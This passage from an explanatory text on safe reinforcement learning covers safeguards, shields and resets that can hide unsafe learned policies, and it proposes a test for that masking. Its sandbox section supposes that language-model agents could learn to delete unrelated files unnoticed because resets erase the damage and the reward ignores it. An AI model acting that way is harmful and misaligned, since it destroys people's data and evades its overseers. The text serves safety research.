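Wagener and colleagues designed a method, SAILR, that comes with a guarantee for the policy after the safeguard has gone. It uses a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting states, and an estimate of each action's risk, meaning the chance of eventual failure if the backup policy takes over afterwards. The safeguard blocks an action if

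risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup policy's action > η

where η is a small threshold. Leave no Trace looks only at the value of the proposed action, so it may block everything in a state where the reset policy is weak. SAILR allows an action there if the backup policy would do no better.

When SAILR blocks an action, the backup policy takes the robot to safety. In the training data, however, the attempt ends at that moment with a reward of −1. All ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent always earns less by triggering the safeguard than by avoiding it.

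For small values of η and σ, the theorem then states that

P(failure without the safeguard) ≤ R + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here R is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the usual starting states, and σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. The last term, ε, is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the training task. Later failures count for less, as later rewards do.

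With γ = 0.99, R = 0.01, no error, a threshold of zero and ε = 0.02, the chance of failure is at most 3%. But returns can be as high as 100, so an ε of 0.02 requires a nearly perfect policy. A policy that falls short of the optimal return by 1, which is 1% of the maximum, has a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The risk estimates also have to be accurate, since σ + η = 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the bound.

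Another condition is that every state must offer at least one action the safeguard would not block. Wagener and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose one path earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the safeguard blocks every action, while the only other path earns nothing. In training, the first path is worth 1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent learns to take it. The backup policy rescues the agent each time during training, but without the safeguard the learned policy always fails.

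Something similar seems to have happened in experiments by Wagener and colleagues. They trained a simulated cheetah to run while keeping one part of its body within a set range of heights. One version of the safeguard predicted the height after a single action and intervened if that height was too close to the limits. With this version, the cheetah had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the safeguard was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because some states left the cheetah no permitted action. Versions that predicted several steps ahead led to policies that were consistently safe without the safeguard.

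The one-step safeguard clearly masked an unsafe cheetah policy, which had a perfect safety record in training. The versions with lookahead show that a safeguard can avoid masking if it meets the right conditions. The guarantee still covers only the usual starting states, so it does not rule out unsafe behavior from unfamiliar ones.

### Withdrawing the safeguard gradually

A designer can also remove the safeguard before training ends, while the agent can still learn from its mistakes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this in six grid worlds where the agent could not observe the full state. In one version, they switched the shield off after the first 1,000 attempts. In another, they gradually lowered its probability of applying from 1 to 0, so the agent met an occasional penalty while the shield still blocked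 most of its mistakes.

The table gives average violations across the six tasks. Each attempt can include at most one violation, so the figures must be totals over the 5,000 attempts.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

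In the experiments by Carr and colleagues, even agents that suddenly lost their shield ended up with about half as many violations as agents that never had one. Könighofer and colleagues found the opposite in most of their experiments. One difference is that Carr's agents kept learning for thousands of attempts after losing the shield. Rewards in the grid worlds were also rare. The shield helped the agents reach the goal often enough to learn the task, and an agent that has learned a good route is less likely to try dangerous ones.

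Withdrawing the shield gradually did far better than removing it suddenly, but it works only if the agent actually commits violations. The 27 violations during learning were harmless in a simulator, but each could be a broken glass on a real table. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield mainly where it is too cautious, for instance because it forbids some states that are unfortunate but not critical for safety.

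The equivalent for hard resets would be to lengthen the time between them as the agent improves. This helped Wu and colleagues' robot finish more of its tasks, but its success rate doesn't show whether it also caused less damage.

Finally, the designer can keep the safeguard after training, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend for shields. This makes the training record relevant again, because the agent is deployed with the same protection it had in training. Filters are software and can usually be deployed with the agent, but hard resets are more difficult to keep, because a home has no technician standing by and restoring a snapshot does not unsend an email.

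### Agents trained in disposable sandboxes

The same reasoning applies to language models that learn to repair software in sandboxes, where a fresh copy replaces the old one after every attempt. If the score depends only on whether the repaired program passes its tests, an attempt that passes gets full marks even if it wiped an unrelated folder, and an attempt that fails gets zero whether or not it did. The agent also never has to work in the damaged sandbox on its next task.

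The reset hides more here than it did with the puck. A fallen puck at least lowers the reward for the rest of the attempt, but a deleted folder may not affect the reward at all, so the agent could learn to delete files whenever this is slightly quicker. A command log would still contain the deletion, but someone would have to look for it.

This is an argument about incentives, and the experiments above can't show how large the effect is, since they all used games or simulated control tasks. The problem could also be smaller for language models than for those agents. Before they enter a sandbox, language models learn from a great deal of text, including many warnings about deleting other people's files, and developers may train them further on safe behaviour.

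An incident on a live system also cannot show that resets caused the behavior, because a model trained without disposable sandboxes might have done the same thing. To isolate the effect of resets, a developer would need to train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of attempts. One copy would start every attempt in a fresh sandbox, while damage done by the other would persist into its later attempts, so a tool it deleted would still be missing when it next needed it. If the first copy then deleted more in an identical test, the resets would be the likely cause.

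Persistent damage makes training harder, so the copy trained with it might end up less capable, and that alone could lead to more or fewer accidents. The developer would therefore have to compare copies with similar success rates. An agent trained this way also learns caution only about things it will need again. It would have no reason to spare a stranger's files, so protecting them requires an explicit penalty.

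### A test without the reset

A developer can use the following procedure to measure masking in a trained robot arm or software agent without waiting for an accident.

1. **Freeze the policy.** The agent must not learn during the test, since it would then be a different agent by the end. Because dependence varies between training runs, the developer should test several separately trained copies. Hamilton and colleagues used 10 copies of each kind and 100 attempts per copy.

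2. **Define harm before looking at any results.** For the arm, this could be the number of falls, the number of broken objects and the force of each collision. For the software agent, it could be files changed outside the task folder and messages sent to outsiders. Task success needs its own column, because the docking agents show that it can stay level while violations are frequent.

3. **Build a place where the harm is real to the agent but cheap for everyone else.** The arm can work over a foam floor with plastic cups that have the weight and shape of glasses. The software agent can work on a copy of a server, with a dummy mail service that accepts messages and delivers them to nobody. The experimenter may restore everything, but only after the run is over.

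4. **Choose three sets of starting states.** One set should match training. Another should spread evenly over the positions the agent could meet, as in the mug test. The last should begin just after something has gone wrong, with the puck already on the floor or a needed file already missing. Hard resets remove most of this last kind of experience from training.

5. **Run every start twice, with the safeguard on and with it off.** The two runs should use the same starting state and, where possible, the same random numbers. In the run without the safeguard, nothing should stop the agent at its first failure. It should continue for a fixed time, such as 1,000 steps, so that the count includes the aftermath. If the safeguard is a hard reset, the run with it on should last equally long and include every reset that training would have provided.

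6. **Report both harm figures and the gap, separately for each set of starting states.** A gap that appears only from unfamiliar starts suggests that the training covered too little ground. A gap that appears from the usual starts, before any failure, suggests that a filter or early stop was blocking dangerous actions. A gap that opens only after the first failure is the one to expect from ordinary hard resets.

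The number of attempts limits what a harm-free result can establish. If 100 independent attempts cause no harm, the true rate of harmful attempts could still be as high as about 3%. The developer needs about 3,000 harmless attempts to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. Testing for rare but severe harms will take even more attempts, or starting states chosen to make those harms more likely.

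The comparison also has to be fair. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on safe learning methods and found that some studies had given the safe method an easier range of starting states or tuned only that method's settings. When they corrected such differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

The six steps measure masking, but not whether training with resets made the policy unsafe. To find that out, the developer has to run the same test on a second group of agents, trained on the same task with rare resets or none. When tested without the filter in the 2D docking task, agents trained without it had nearly the same drop in success as agents trained with it. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like a result of training with the filter.
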